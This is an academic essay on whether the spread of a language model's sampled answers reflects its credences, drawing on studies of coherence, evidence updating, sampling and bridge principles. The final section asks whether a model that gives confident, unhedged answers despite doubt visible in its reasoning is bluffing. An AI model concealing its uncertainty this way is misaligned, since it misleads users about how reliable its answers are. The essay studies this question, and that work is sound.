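Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.5, and used a language model to group the answers by meaning. The questions had two steps, such as "Who is married to the director of Fight Club?". They compared each full question with its second step, "Who is married to David Fincher?" in this example, which should be easier because it supplies the director. Yet in 31.0% of cases, the most common answer made up a larger share of the samples for the full question than for the second step.

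They also multiplied the share of the correct answer to the first step by the share of the most common answer to the second. They argue that the product should equal the share of the most common answer to the full question, but the average gap was 0.257. They conclude that current confidence estimates cannot be interpreted as coherent probabilities.

Some of these violations may not be incoherent at all. Suppose a model is sure that Quentin Tarantino directed the film and sure whom Tarantino married, but has little idea about Fincher's marriage. Its top share could be 0.95 on the full question and 0.5 on the second step without breaking any law of probability, because the two answers concern different marriages. The law that applies here is

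P(answer) = Σ P(director) × P(answer | director)

where Σ runs over everyone the model thinks might have directed the film. The product that Matta and colleagues used keeps only the term for the correct director.

Chance also affects the comparison. If the top answer had an underlying share of 0.7 on both questions, it would appear more often in 16 samples of the full question than in 16 samples of the other about 42% of the time.

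Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the whole sum on seven recent models, but with stated probabilities. In one task, a model reads a news source's track record. In separate calls, it gives the probability that the source is careful, the probability that a report is true if the source is careful, the same probability if the source is careless, and the overall probability that the report is true. If the first three are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the last should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the sums calculated from their other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent, and remained so when Potash reworded the questions. The best models of 2026 can therefore state nearly coherent probabilities, but their answer frequencies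 may not be as coherent.

Hidden states may also be more coherent than answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) reports on classifiers trained to estimate the probability of a statement, and of one statement given another, from the hidden states of 12 models. The probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but the median correction needed to make them so was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. Part of this coherence may come from the classifiers, since their training labels already followed the logic being tested.

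### How far rewording moves the shares

Matta and colleagues also asked about each of 1,500 facts in two wordings. The share of replies giving the most common answer differed between wordings by 0.163 on average. Some of this is sampling noise, because two sets of 16 draws with an underlying share of 0.7 differ by about 0.13 on average. The measure also doesn't show whether the most common answer itself changed. The difference would be zero if one wording yielded Fincher in 90% of replies and the other yielded Sofia Coppola in 90%.

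Noise is unlikely to explain all of the sensitivity to wording, though. Its contribution should shrink with more samples, but across six models the average sensitivity rose from 0.438 with four samples per question to 0.508 with 16. When Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step, the gap on two-step questions fell from 0.244 to 0.144, but its sensitivity to wording fell only from 0.498 to 0.488.

A defender could treat these shifts as noise around a stable credence and average over several wordings. Potash's results suggest this would work for some models but not others. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average inconsistency in their stated probabilities. GLM's inconsistency mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging would remove much of it. Gemini's varied just as much but around nonzero values, so a good part of it would remain.

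Adding irrelevant details to a prompt can make a model's forecasts more incoherent than paraphrasing it does. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for forecasts about stock returns and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against them. Irrelevant details could raise this measure of incoherence tenfold. This study, too, used stated forecasts rather than answer frequencies.

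### Adding evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, compared all three ways of measuring confidence as they changed the evidence in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered science, trivia and maths questions, either alone or with a passage:

- Supporting passages explained the correct answer.
- Irrelevant passages belonged to other questions in the same set.
- Conflicting passages replaced every supporting sentence with a false counterpart.
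- Mixed passages kept the supporting text and added false versions of half its sentences.

For the sampling measure, the models answered at temperature 1 and GPT-4o matched answers with the same meaning. These are the averages over the two models and three sets of questions:

| Passage | Stated confidence | Token probability | Top share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
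| Supporting | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Irrelevant | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Conflicting | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Mixed | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Supporting evidence raised confidence on every measure, as it should. Irrelevant text should leave confidence unchanged, and it changed the top share only slightly. Conflicting evidence should lower confidence, but Kim and colleagues found no significant overall effect with any method. They conclude that language models only partly follow the rules of Bayesian updating. Their significance tests compared just six averages per condition, so the tests could easily have missed a real effect.

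A bigger problem with the conclusion is that the rules of updating concern a fixed proposition, while the top share belongs to whichever answer is most common at the time. If a passage leads a model to answer that animal cells get their energy from chloroplasts, the share for mitochondria will fall sharply, but the top share may rise. Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-3.5 on the maths problems. With conflicting passages, its top share doubled from 0.42 to 0.84 while its accuracy fell from 12% to 3%. The passages changed its answers a great deal, in the direction one would expect from a reader who trusted them.

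Irrelevant passages pose the reverse problem. On science questions, they lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 69% to 55%, so its answers must have changed more than the small fall in the average share of the most common answer suggests. A proper test would compare the share of a particular answer with and without the passage.

Kim and colleagues also wrote pairs of passages that gave the same correct answer but differed in reliability. For the two GPT models, more reliable passages significantly raised stated confidence and the top share, but not token probability. In an additional test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, replacing a reputable authority with an anonymous post or private individual lowered stated confidence from 0.98 to 0.82, while the top share went from 0.97 to 0.99. If a less reliable source lowers a model's confidence without making another answer more likely, the model will keep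 repeating the source's answer, and the top share will not fall.

These models are now old. Potash's tasks, which again concerned stated probabilities, also required models to weigh evidence. Near 50%, the average error of GPT-6.1 Sol would be about eight percentage points.

### When a model does not choose at random

Frequencies can reveal a credence only if the model's answers vary with it. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, which they presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, asked whether models choose at random in the first place. They examined a procedure that psychologists use to infer people's prior beliefs, and that other researchers had applied to language models:

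1. The model learns how many of ten coin tosses came up heads and predicts the number of heads in 100 tosses.
2. A program treats the prediction as the coin's bias and simulates ten new tosses.
3. The model receives the new result, and the cycle repeats many times.

If the model draws each prediction at random from its beliefs about the coin, given the tosses, the predictions eventually follow its prior belief about coins, wherever the cycle began. If it instead always repeats the observed proportion, predicting 70 after seven heads in ten, the simulated tosses drift until they come up all heads or all tails, and stay that way. A cycle that begins with seven heads ends at all heads 70% of the time. Researchers could mistake this result for a belief that every coin is completely biased.

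Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting point, with every model at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting point, almost exactly as the fixed rule predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start, which Cui and Yu take as a sign of random choice. GPT-4o always drifted to all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads and otherwise followed a nearly fixed rule. When the task was to predict how long a person of a given age would live, all the models appeared to choose randomly.

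The test is better at detecting fixed rules than at confirming random choice. Suppose a model followed a fixed rule that moved every estimate slightly towards 50, so that it always predicted 67 after seven heads. It would never get stuck at either extreme and would reach the same distribution from any start, so it would pass as random without ever making a random choice.

Fixed answers are a serious problem for sampling faithfulness. If a model always predicts 70 heads in 100 coin tosses, that answer has a frequency of 100%. But even someone who knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time should give exactly 70 heads a credence of less than 9%. The model is reporting its best estimate, and how often it repeats that estimate gives no information about how uncertain the estimate is.

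Matta and colleagues themselves point out that a rational agent that only wants to be right gives its most probable answer to a factual question. With a credence of 0.6 in Fincher and 0.4 in Tarantino, it would name Fincher every time. Reinforcement learning for correct answers teaches a model to do the same. Fincher would then make up 100% of the sampled answers, whereas sampling faithfulness requires 60%.

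Near-certainty can also make incoherence harder to detect. In Matta and colleagues' experiments, stated confidence mostly passed the test on two-step questions because it was almost always close to 1, and the product of two values close to 1 is also close to 1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) warns that larger models may look more coherent partly because they become "more confidently degenerate".

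### The comparison with human incoherence

People violate the laws of probability too. They tend to give a claim and its negation probabilities that sum to one, but when they judge three or more exclusive possibilities separately, the probabilities sum to more than one. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked four models, including GPT-4, to state the probabilities of weather and political events and of their combinations. The answers deviated from the laws of probability in much the same pattern as people's. If people have credences despite being incoherent, a model's incoherence alone cannot show that it has none.

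This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect coherence, but it doesn't show that answer frequencies behave like degrees of belief. Random numbers are also incoherent, and nobody takes them for beliefs. The resemblance to people matters more than incoherence alone, and it does not extend to the results for Qwen3.8-27B.

One explanation of the human pattern, the Bayesian Sampler, holds that a person has a coherent underlying probability θ and estimates it from N mental samples, combined with a prior of strength β that favours neither side. The average judgment is then

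(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 0.9 produces an average judgment of 0.83, and its complement of 0.1 produces 0.17, so the two still sum to one. Three equally likely possibilities each get 0.36, for a total of 1.08. Qwen3.8-27B's "yes" probabilities summed to 0.74 on average for a claim and its negation, and to 0.71 for three exclusive labels. This account of human error does not explain sums so far below one.

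Even where the explanation fitted, it would also weaken the case for using sampling to measure credence. It keeps people's credences coherent by separating them from the judgments they report, so a person can have a credence of 0.9 but report 0.83. If the same explanation applied to a language model, its answer frequencies would be a distorted sign of some underlying credence. The model could still have credences, but a researcher could not read them directly from the frequencies.

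## Whether the spread of answers is the model's own credence

One way to explain incoherent judgments is to treat them as distorted signs of an underlying coherent credence. A bolder view is that there is no underlying credence, and a degree of belief is just a tendency to give one answer rather than another. If that view is right, a model that names David Fincher in 95 of 100 replies has a credence of about 0.95 that he directed *Fight Club*. Critics reply that any speaker's chance of saying something, human or not, can differ from the speaker's degree of belief in it.

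### The thermometer argument

The spread of answers may not seem like a fact about the model, because so much of what produces it is outside the model. A program supplies random numbers and runs the model a hundred times, and a second model usually sorts the replies. The 95% figure doesn't appear in any of the hundred runs.

But measuring a quantity with outside equipment does not make the quantity external. A nurse needs a thermometer to measure a patient's fever, but the fever still belongs to the patient. Similarly, the model's weights determine how likely it is to name Fincher in reply to a given question, whether or not anyone ever asks. The random numbers affect only how accurately the researcher estimates that likelihood.

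The temperature and the rule for which answers count as the same are harder to treat as just part of the measuring equipment, because changing them changes the quantity being measured. But once a researcher has fixed both, the spread of answers is a disposition of the model.

A loaded die is also disposed to land on six, though it has no credence, so the argument shows only that the spread belongs to the model. A mercury thermometer counts as measuring temperature because physicists can explain why mercury rises with heat. Anyone who claims that the spread measures a credence needs a similar explanation of how the two are connected.

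### People as samplers

*Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, by the philosopher Icard, proposes a connection between sampling and credence in people. On this account, a person's intuitive model of how the world works generates possible situations, and the person's probability for an event is roughly the proportion of those situations in which the event occurs.

A small network shows how this could work without any stored probabilities. Five nodes stand for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, and each pair of nodes has a weight that is positive if the two objects tend to occur together. A program repeatedly picks a node at random and switches it on with probability

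1 / (1 + exp(−s))

where s is the sum of the weights that link it to the nodes currently on. After many steps, the nodes that are on describe one imagined room. If the program keeps the window and the lamp switched on, 81% of the rooms contain a chair. If it keeps the stove and the sink on, 24% do. The ten weights determine the answers to 80 such questions, and the network stores none of the answers.

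Icard holds that a subjective probability should capture how plausible the possibilities look from the agent's own point of view, respond to evidence, and combine with the agent's desires to guide choices. Answer frequencies roughly meet the second condition, since supporting passages made the replies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o more consistent. The other two conditions are harder to check in a language model.

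Psychologists have found signs that people answer by sampling. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) discusses an experiment in which people predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to that of an ideal predictor who knew how long cakes really take. Individual answers varied widely, and across seven kinds of everyday quantity their distribution closely matched the probabilities the ideal predictor would assign. People seemed to think of one or a few possible baking times and base their answer on those.

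Answering from a few mental samples is less accurate than always giving the likelier answer. If someone has calibrated credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in two answers, always giving the likelier one is right 70% of the time, going with the majority of three samples is right 61% of the time, and answering with a single sample is right 58% of the time. Vul and colleagues argue that samples take time, so a person with many decisions to make can do best overall by settling each one quickly. They also quote other psychologists who object that a mind working from two samples is doing something different in kind from Bayesian inference.

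Variation across a group does not show that any individual samples, however. Each person might always give the same answer, and people might differ only because they know different things. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler therefore tested individuals twice in 2008. They asked eight questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked for a second, different guess without having warned anyone. One group of 255 people gave the second guess immediately, and another group of 173 gave it three weeks later. These are the mean squared errors:

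| Time of second guess | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |

Averaging reduced the error of the first guess by 8% in the immediate group and by 18% in the delayed group. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues preregistered a replication with students in Leuven, *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), and found the benefit in both conditions.

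Some of the benefit is simple arithmetic. For any two guesses,

squared error of the average = mean of the two squared errors − (difference between the guesses)² / 4

so the average always beats the mean of the two errors unless the guesses are identical. It need not beat the first guess, which was the better of the two here. That it did so, and by more after a delay, indicates that the two guesses had partly independent errors.

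Steegen and colleagues think the effect suggests that people store knowledge as probability distributions and draw their answers from them. But the effect could also come from random noise that doesn't reflect uncertainty, just as averaging several readings from a jittery kitchen scale gives a more accurate weight. Their explanation requires a person's guesses to vary more on questions where the person is less sure, and errors averaged over all eight questions cannot show whether they did. The request for a different guess may also have caused some of the variation.

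Researchers have run something closer to the missing test on language models. The models' answers vary more on questions they get wrong, which is why semantic entropy detects errors. In this respect the evidence is better for models than for people, although it links the spread of answers to error, and a model can be wrong without being unsure.

The human research also weakens the objection that models can't have credences because the network need not contain a number such as 0.95 before the model replies. According to *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain*, human brains draw samples from memory or mental simulation and do not represent probabilities or calculate with them. If that is right, anyone who requires a stored number would have to deny that people have credences too.

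### A chance of answering is not yet a belief

Sampling faithfulness needs an argument because a model's credence in an answer and its chance of giving that answer differ by definition. As Matta and colleagues define them, the credence reflects the model's ignorance of a fixed fact, while the chance depends on the random drawing of tokens.

How far they differ depends on how an agent gets from its beliefs to its answers. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in Fincher and 0.3 in Tarantino:

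| How the agent chooses its answer | Share of replies that name Fincher |
|---|---|
| It always gives the likelier answer | 100% |
| It gives the majority of 15 mental samples | 95% |
| It gives the majority of three mental samples | 78% |
| It gives a single mental sample | 70% |
| It tosses a coin | 50% |

Someone who sees only the replies cannot infer the 0.7 without knowing which of these rules the agent follows. Even on Icard's account, the frequency of a person's answers equals their credence only if they answer from one or two mental samples.

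Icard gives an example in which people do not seem to sample at all. A die has five red sides and one green side, and someone has to guess which colour will come up. Nearly everyone says red, whereas only about five in six would if each person answered from a single mental sample. Even people who went with the majority of three samples would say green about 7% of the time. A strong conviction may also have nothing to do with imagined cases. Icard thinks it very likely that the complexity classes P and NP differ, and bases this on mathematical evidence and expert opinion rather than on the share of imagined scenarios in which they do.

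An agent can give random answers without having any doubt about the matter in question. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair may call heads half the time. That rate matches their credence of 0.5 that the next toss will land heads, but their credence that the coin is fair is 1. The prompts in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) instead describe a coin with an unknown, fixed probability of heads and ask for the next outcome. A person who knew nothing more about that coin might also call heads half the time. Neither this frequency nor the credence in heads, which is 0.5 for both people, reflects the large difference in what they know. Since credences in general have this limit, it is no reason to deny that a frequency can be a credence.

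At temperature 1, a program draws each token according to the model's own probabilities, so we know how the output distribution produces a reply. But the output distribution would also have to match what the model believes, and that depends on training. Training on text favours matching the observed frequencies, while rewarding right answers favours always giving the most likely one. A share of 70% could therefore reflect different beliefs in a base model and in a model that has gone through reinforcement learning. A model that weighs several candidates in its chain of thought before choosing may also be doing something like sampling several answers internally and giving the most common one.

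Even Icard does not think frequency alone is enough for a degree of belief, as two examples about snakes show. A hiker who sees a snake may at once imagine that it is poisonous, despite knowing on reflection that poisonous snakes are rare in the area. Icard is inclined to say that the hiker's mind does treat the danger as probable, because the hiker recoils. But if the hiker kept imagining that the snake was about to recite Shakespeare, and this had no effect on what the hiker did, the imagining would not count as a degree of belief. GPT-4o's habit of choosing 42 when asked for a random number seems more like the second example, because the model chooses 42 very often without thereby treating any proposition as likely.

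### Imitating many writers

A language model learns from text by many people, some of whom are wrong. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Murray Shanahan and two co-authors described chatbots as playing roles. If that is right, a model whose answers vary may be imitating different people instead of expressing its own doubts.

Suppose that 60% of the people who answer a question about *Fight Club* online are film enthusiasts, who name Fincher 95% of the time, and that the rest are careless and name him 50% of the time. A model that predicts such text well gives Fincher a probability of

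0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

None of these writers needs to have a credence of 0.77, and neither does the model. The model could in principle contain conclusive information that Fincher directed the film and still predict that many people will get it wrong.

Researchers can test this explanation by specifying the writer. If the prompt says that a film historian is answering and Fincher's share rises to nearly 100%, most of the original spread came from the variety of writers. If the answers still vary, the model cannot predict what a film historian would say. For a question that historians almost always get right, that inability is hard to distinguish from not knowing the answer. People's beliefs can depend on experts in the same way, as Icard's belief about P and NP does.

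Instruction tuning reduces the problem by training the model to play mainly one character, a helpful assistant. But one can still ask whether any doubts belong to the model or only to the assistant, since a novelist who writes dialogue for a hesitant detective need not be hesitant. Similarly, Keeling and Street report that developers who want honest models do not consider calibration enough if a model achieves it merely by imitating a calibrated person.

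The comparison with a novelist has a limit, because a character can pretend not to know something but cannot supply facts that its author lacks. If a model consistently answers thousands of obscure questions correctly, the network must contain the information, whichever character is speaking. Scattered answers are weaker evidence of ignorance than consistent correct answers are of knowledge, since a model that knows the answer could scatter its answers while imitating people who do not.

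### Three bridge principles

Even if the assistant's doubts are the model's own, probabilities attach to tokens and credences attach to propositions. Keeling and Street look for a principle that connects the two, and test three candidates on the probabilities that a model computes when someone asks it to affirm or deny a claim. Suppose the question is "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and these are the probabilities of the model's first token:

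| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| "yes", "sure" or "absolutely" | 0.15 |
| "No" or an equivalent | 0.12 |
| "probably" | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" | 0.06 |

The simple bridge principle equates the model's credence with the probability it assigns to "Yes", which is 0.55 here. The principle fails because "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the claim just as well, and there is no reason to ignore their probabilities.

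The additive bridge principle includes them and gives a credence of 0.70 that Fincher directed the film. But if the principle also applies to denials, the credence that he did not direct it is 0.12, and the two credences sum to 0.82 rather than 1. The remaining 0.18 belongs to tokens that neither affirm nor deny the claim.

**The normalised bridge principle** divides the probability of the affirmative tokens by the combined probability of the affirmative and negative tokens, which gives 0.70/0.82, or about 0.85. It leaves out "triangle" because that token expresses no attitude to the claim, but it also leaves out "probably", which does express one.

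A more complicated principle would have to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably", and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do so. One could count "probably" as a credence of 0.75, "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, and take the weighted average, which is about 0.84. This would give the average confidence expressed by the model's one-word replies, but it would treat every plain "Yes" as completely certain, which is not how people use the word. Any principle must also account for the wording of the question, because "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities.

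Even when whole answers are sampled, their spread can miss doubt that the model expresses in words. A model that replies "It was probably Fincher" in all 100 trials has a top share of 100% and a semantic entropy of zero, although every reply expresses some doubt. If only half of the replies contain "probably", a strict entailment test may put them in a separate cluster, because "It was Fincher" implies "It was probably Fincher" but not the reverse. The entropy would then be higher than when every reply is hedged, although the model has expressed less doubt.

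Keeling and Street's main objection to answer frequencies, apart from distorting settings, is that nobody has identified a mechanism that would make these frequencies track credences reliably. They advise caution until someone does.

They also consider it unsettled whether language models have credences at all. Classifiers can use a model's hidden states to predict better than chance whether a statement is true, which suggests that the model has some attitude to the statement, but that attitude might not be a belief. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements, a classifier could predict truth from those desires. And even if the model believes the statement, it may not have a degree of confidence in it.

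For these reasons, someone might prefer to treat the spread as a useful number without making any claim about credences. Keeling and Street reject this as an account of what researchers mean, because many researchers want models to be honest about their internal states, which is possible only if the models have such states. But someone who only wants to detect errors can still take this view.

### Semantic calibration as a mechanism

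A year after Keeling and Street wrote, Nakkiran and colleagues published a theory of semantic calibration that nearly supplies the missing mechanism for some models. According to this theory, a base model becomes calibrated by learning to estimate, before it replies, how likely it is to name Fincher.

That estimate would have many of the features a mentalist looks for in a credence. It is a state inside the model, it has a strength, and it helps explain what the model writes. It also responds to evidence, at least during training.

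When a model is asked who directed a film, the spread of its answers reflects its estimate of which name the text will contain, rather than who directed it. The likely name is usually the right one if most writers get the fact right, but not if most of them repeat a myth. Text prediction therefore connects the spread to the truth only through the reliability of the people who wrote the text.

Calibration is also too coarse to show that the spread tracks a credence on each question. Suppose the evidence a model has learned supports its answer to degree 0.9 on half of a set of questions and to degree 0.5 on the other half. If the model gave its answer in 70% of replies to every question, it would be perfectly calibrated on the set, but its spread would not match the evidence on any question.

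The mechanism applies mainly to base models that answer immediately, because preference training, reinforcement learning and long reasoning can break semantic calibration. The objection that no mechanism connects frequencies to credences is therefore weaker for base models, but it still applies to most of the models people use. Training that rewards wrong answers for disagreeing with each other makes the spread more useful for detecting errors, but doesn't necessarily make it a measure of the model's doubt.

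### Knowledge that a single reply does not use

A model's sampled answers can vary widely even when each one is worded confidently. Farquhar and colleagues conclude from the success of semantic entropy that language models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier research suggested, and add that "they just don’t know they know what they don’t know".

In the sotorasib example, the model's replies alternate between two protein variants, which suggests that it doesn't know the answer, but each reply names one variant without expressing doubt. Semantic entropy also detected errors better than the models' own verdicts under the P(True) prompt, even though that prompt showed them their sampled answers.

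The word "know" may be too generous, since sampling a model informs the researcher about its ignorance but doesn't inform the model. The models may also have failed to use the spread of their own answers partly because they weren't capable enough, since P(True) seemed to improve with model size. Models have nevertheless mostly failed to describe their answer distributions in a single reply.

A credence may not have to be reportable. People often use states that they cannot report. Icard notes that in older experiments on choice, people gave different answers to a repeated question without realising it. The brain may also use probabilities to work out the structure of a sentence, and nobody can introspect those. Requiring credences to be reportable would therefore exclude many states that psychologists treat as subjective probabilities.

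Whether a credence has to be usable within a single reply depends on the theory of belief:

Behaviourist views require a model's choices to fit the spread of its answers, but they do not require the model to be aware of that spread. Suppose researchers offer a model a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if Fincher directed the film. If the model accepts when it names Fincher in 95% of replies and refuses when it names him in 40%, its choices fit the spread. If it accepts in both cases, a behaviourist will infer a credence of at least 0.6 in both, whatever the spread. The model makes each choice in a single reply, so its choices can fit the spread only if something correlated with the spread influences single replies.

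**Dispositional views** identify a belief with a set of tendencies, which a person has even while asleep. On this view, the spread needs no special access, because a disposition exists even when nothing triggers it. But a belief usually involves many tendencies. Someone who believes the ice on a pond is thin will say so if asked, stay off it, warn other people and be surprised if a lorry drives across. A tendency to name Fincher in reply to one question is at most a small part of such a set, and it is weaker if rewording the question changes the answer.

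**Functionalist views** define a credence by its causes and effects. Evidence should change it, and it should influence other beliefs and combine with goals to produce actions. Keeling and Street point out that such a view is the simplest way to make sense of the idea that a computer and a brain could have the same type of mental state. On this view, a wide spread of answers reflects the model's own credence only if the information behind it also affects something else the model does, such as whether it looks up the answer, qualifies its reply or refuses a risky bet. The model need not be able to describe the spread.

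A direct test would give a model a search tool and compare how often it searches on questions where its unaided answers agree and on questions where they vary. Researchers would have to hold the topic and apparent difficulty fixed, because a model could learn to search whenever a question looked obscure. If the model still searched more when its unaided answers varied, the state that produces the spread would be functioning partly as a credence, by influencing when the model looks for more information.

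*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses many responses from a model to infer an underlying belief about each case, then tests how well that belief predicts the model's other outputs. In the best models, a single stated probability recovers over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of responses. In weak models it recovers much less, and the inferred belief is less coherently related to the model's behaviour. The best models therefore seem to have something like a graded belief that they can state in one reply and that is connected to their behaviour. But the single measurement was a probability that the model stated on request, so the result does not show that the spread of sampled answers measures the same belief.

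If a model's stated probability predicts its actions well but differs from its answer frequencies, a functionalist has good reason to take the stated probability as the better measure of the model's credence. This is a problem for anyone who holds that credences are sampling propensities, because they would have to say that the model acts on something other than its credence.

### Flat answers and honesty

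Suppose a model is asked 100 times who directed *Fight Club* and names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times. One user receives the reply "Sofia Coppola directed *Fight Club*". The answer is false, and it sounds much more confident than a credence of 0.35 would justify. Keeling and Street quote developers who distinguish between giving accurate information and being honest about one's internal state. If the spread is the model's credence, the reply does neither.

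The reply is not necessarily dishonest. People who bluff hide doubts that they are aware of or could easily become aware of. If nothing about the other 65 replies influences this one, the model has no doubt available to hide. It is more like someone who sincerely estimates that 20% of the world's airports are in the United States and three weeks later sincerely says 40%. That person is unreliable and perhaps overconfident, but isn't lying either time.

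The charge is more plausible if the same conversation contains signs of doubt. A model might weigh Fincher against Coppola in its chain of thought, find no reason to prefer either, and then give the user one name without qualification. The model would then have had that doubt available when it wrote the answer.

Hidden states are a harder case because they carry some information about the spread of answers before the reply begins, but the network may never use it. Researchers could strengthen that signal and see whether the model's replies start to express uncertainty. If they did, the model would already have had a way to turn the signal into words, and its unhedged answers would look more like bluffing, perhaps because training had rewarded confident guesses. If the answers only became more varied, it would be more accurate to say that the model did not know how unsure it was.
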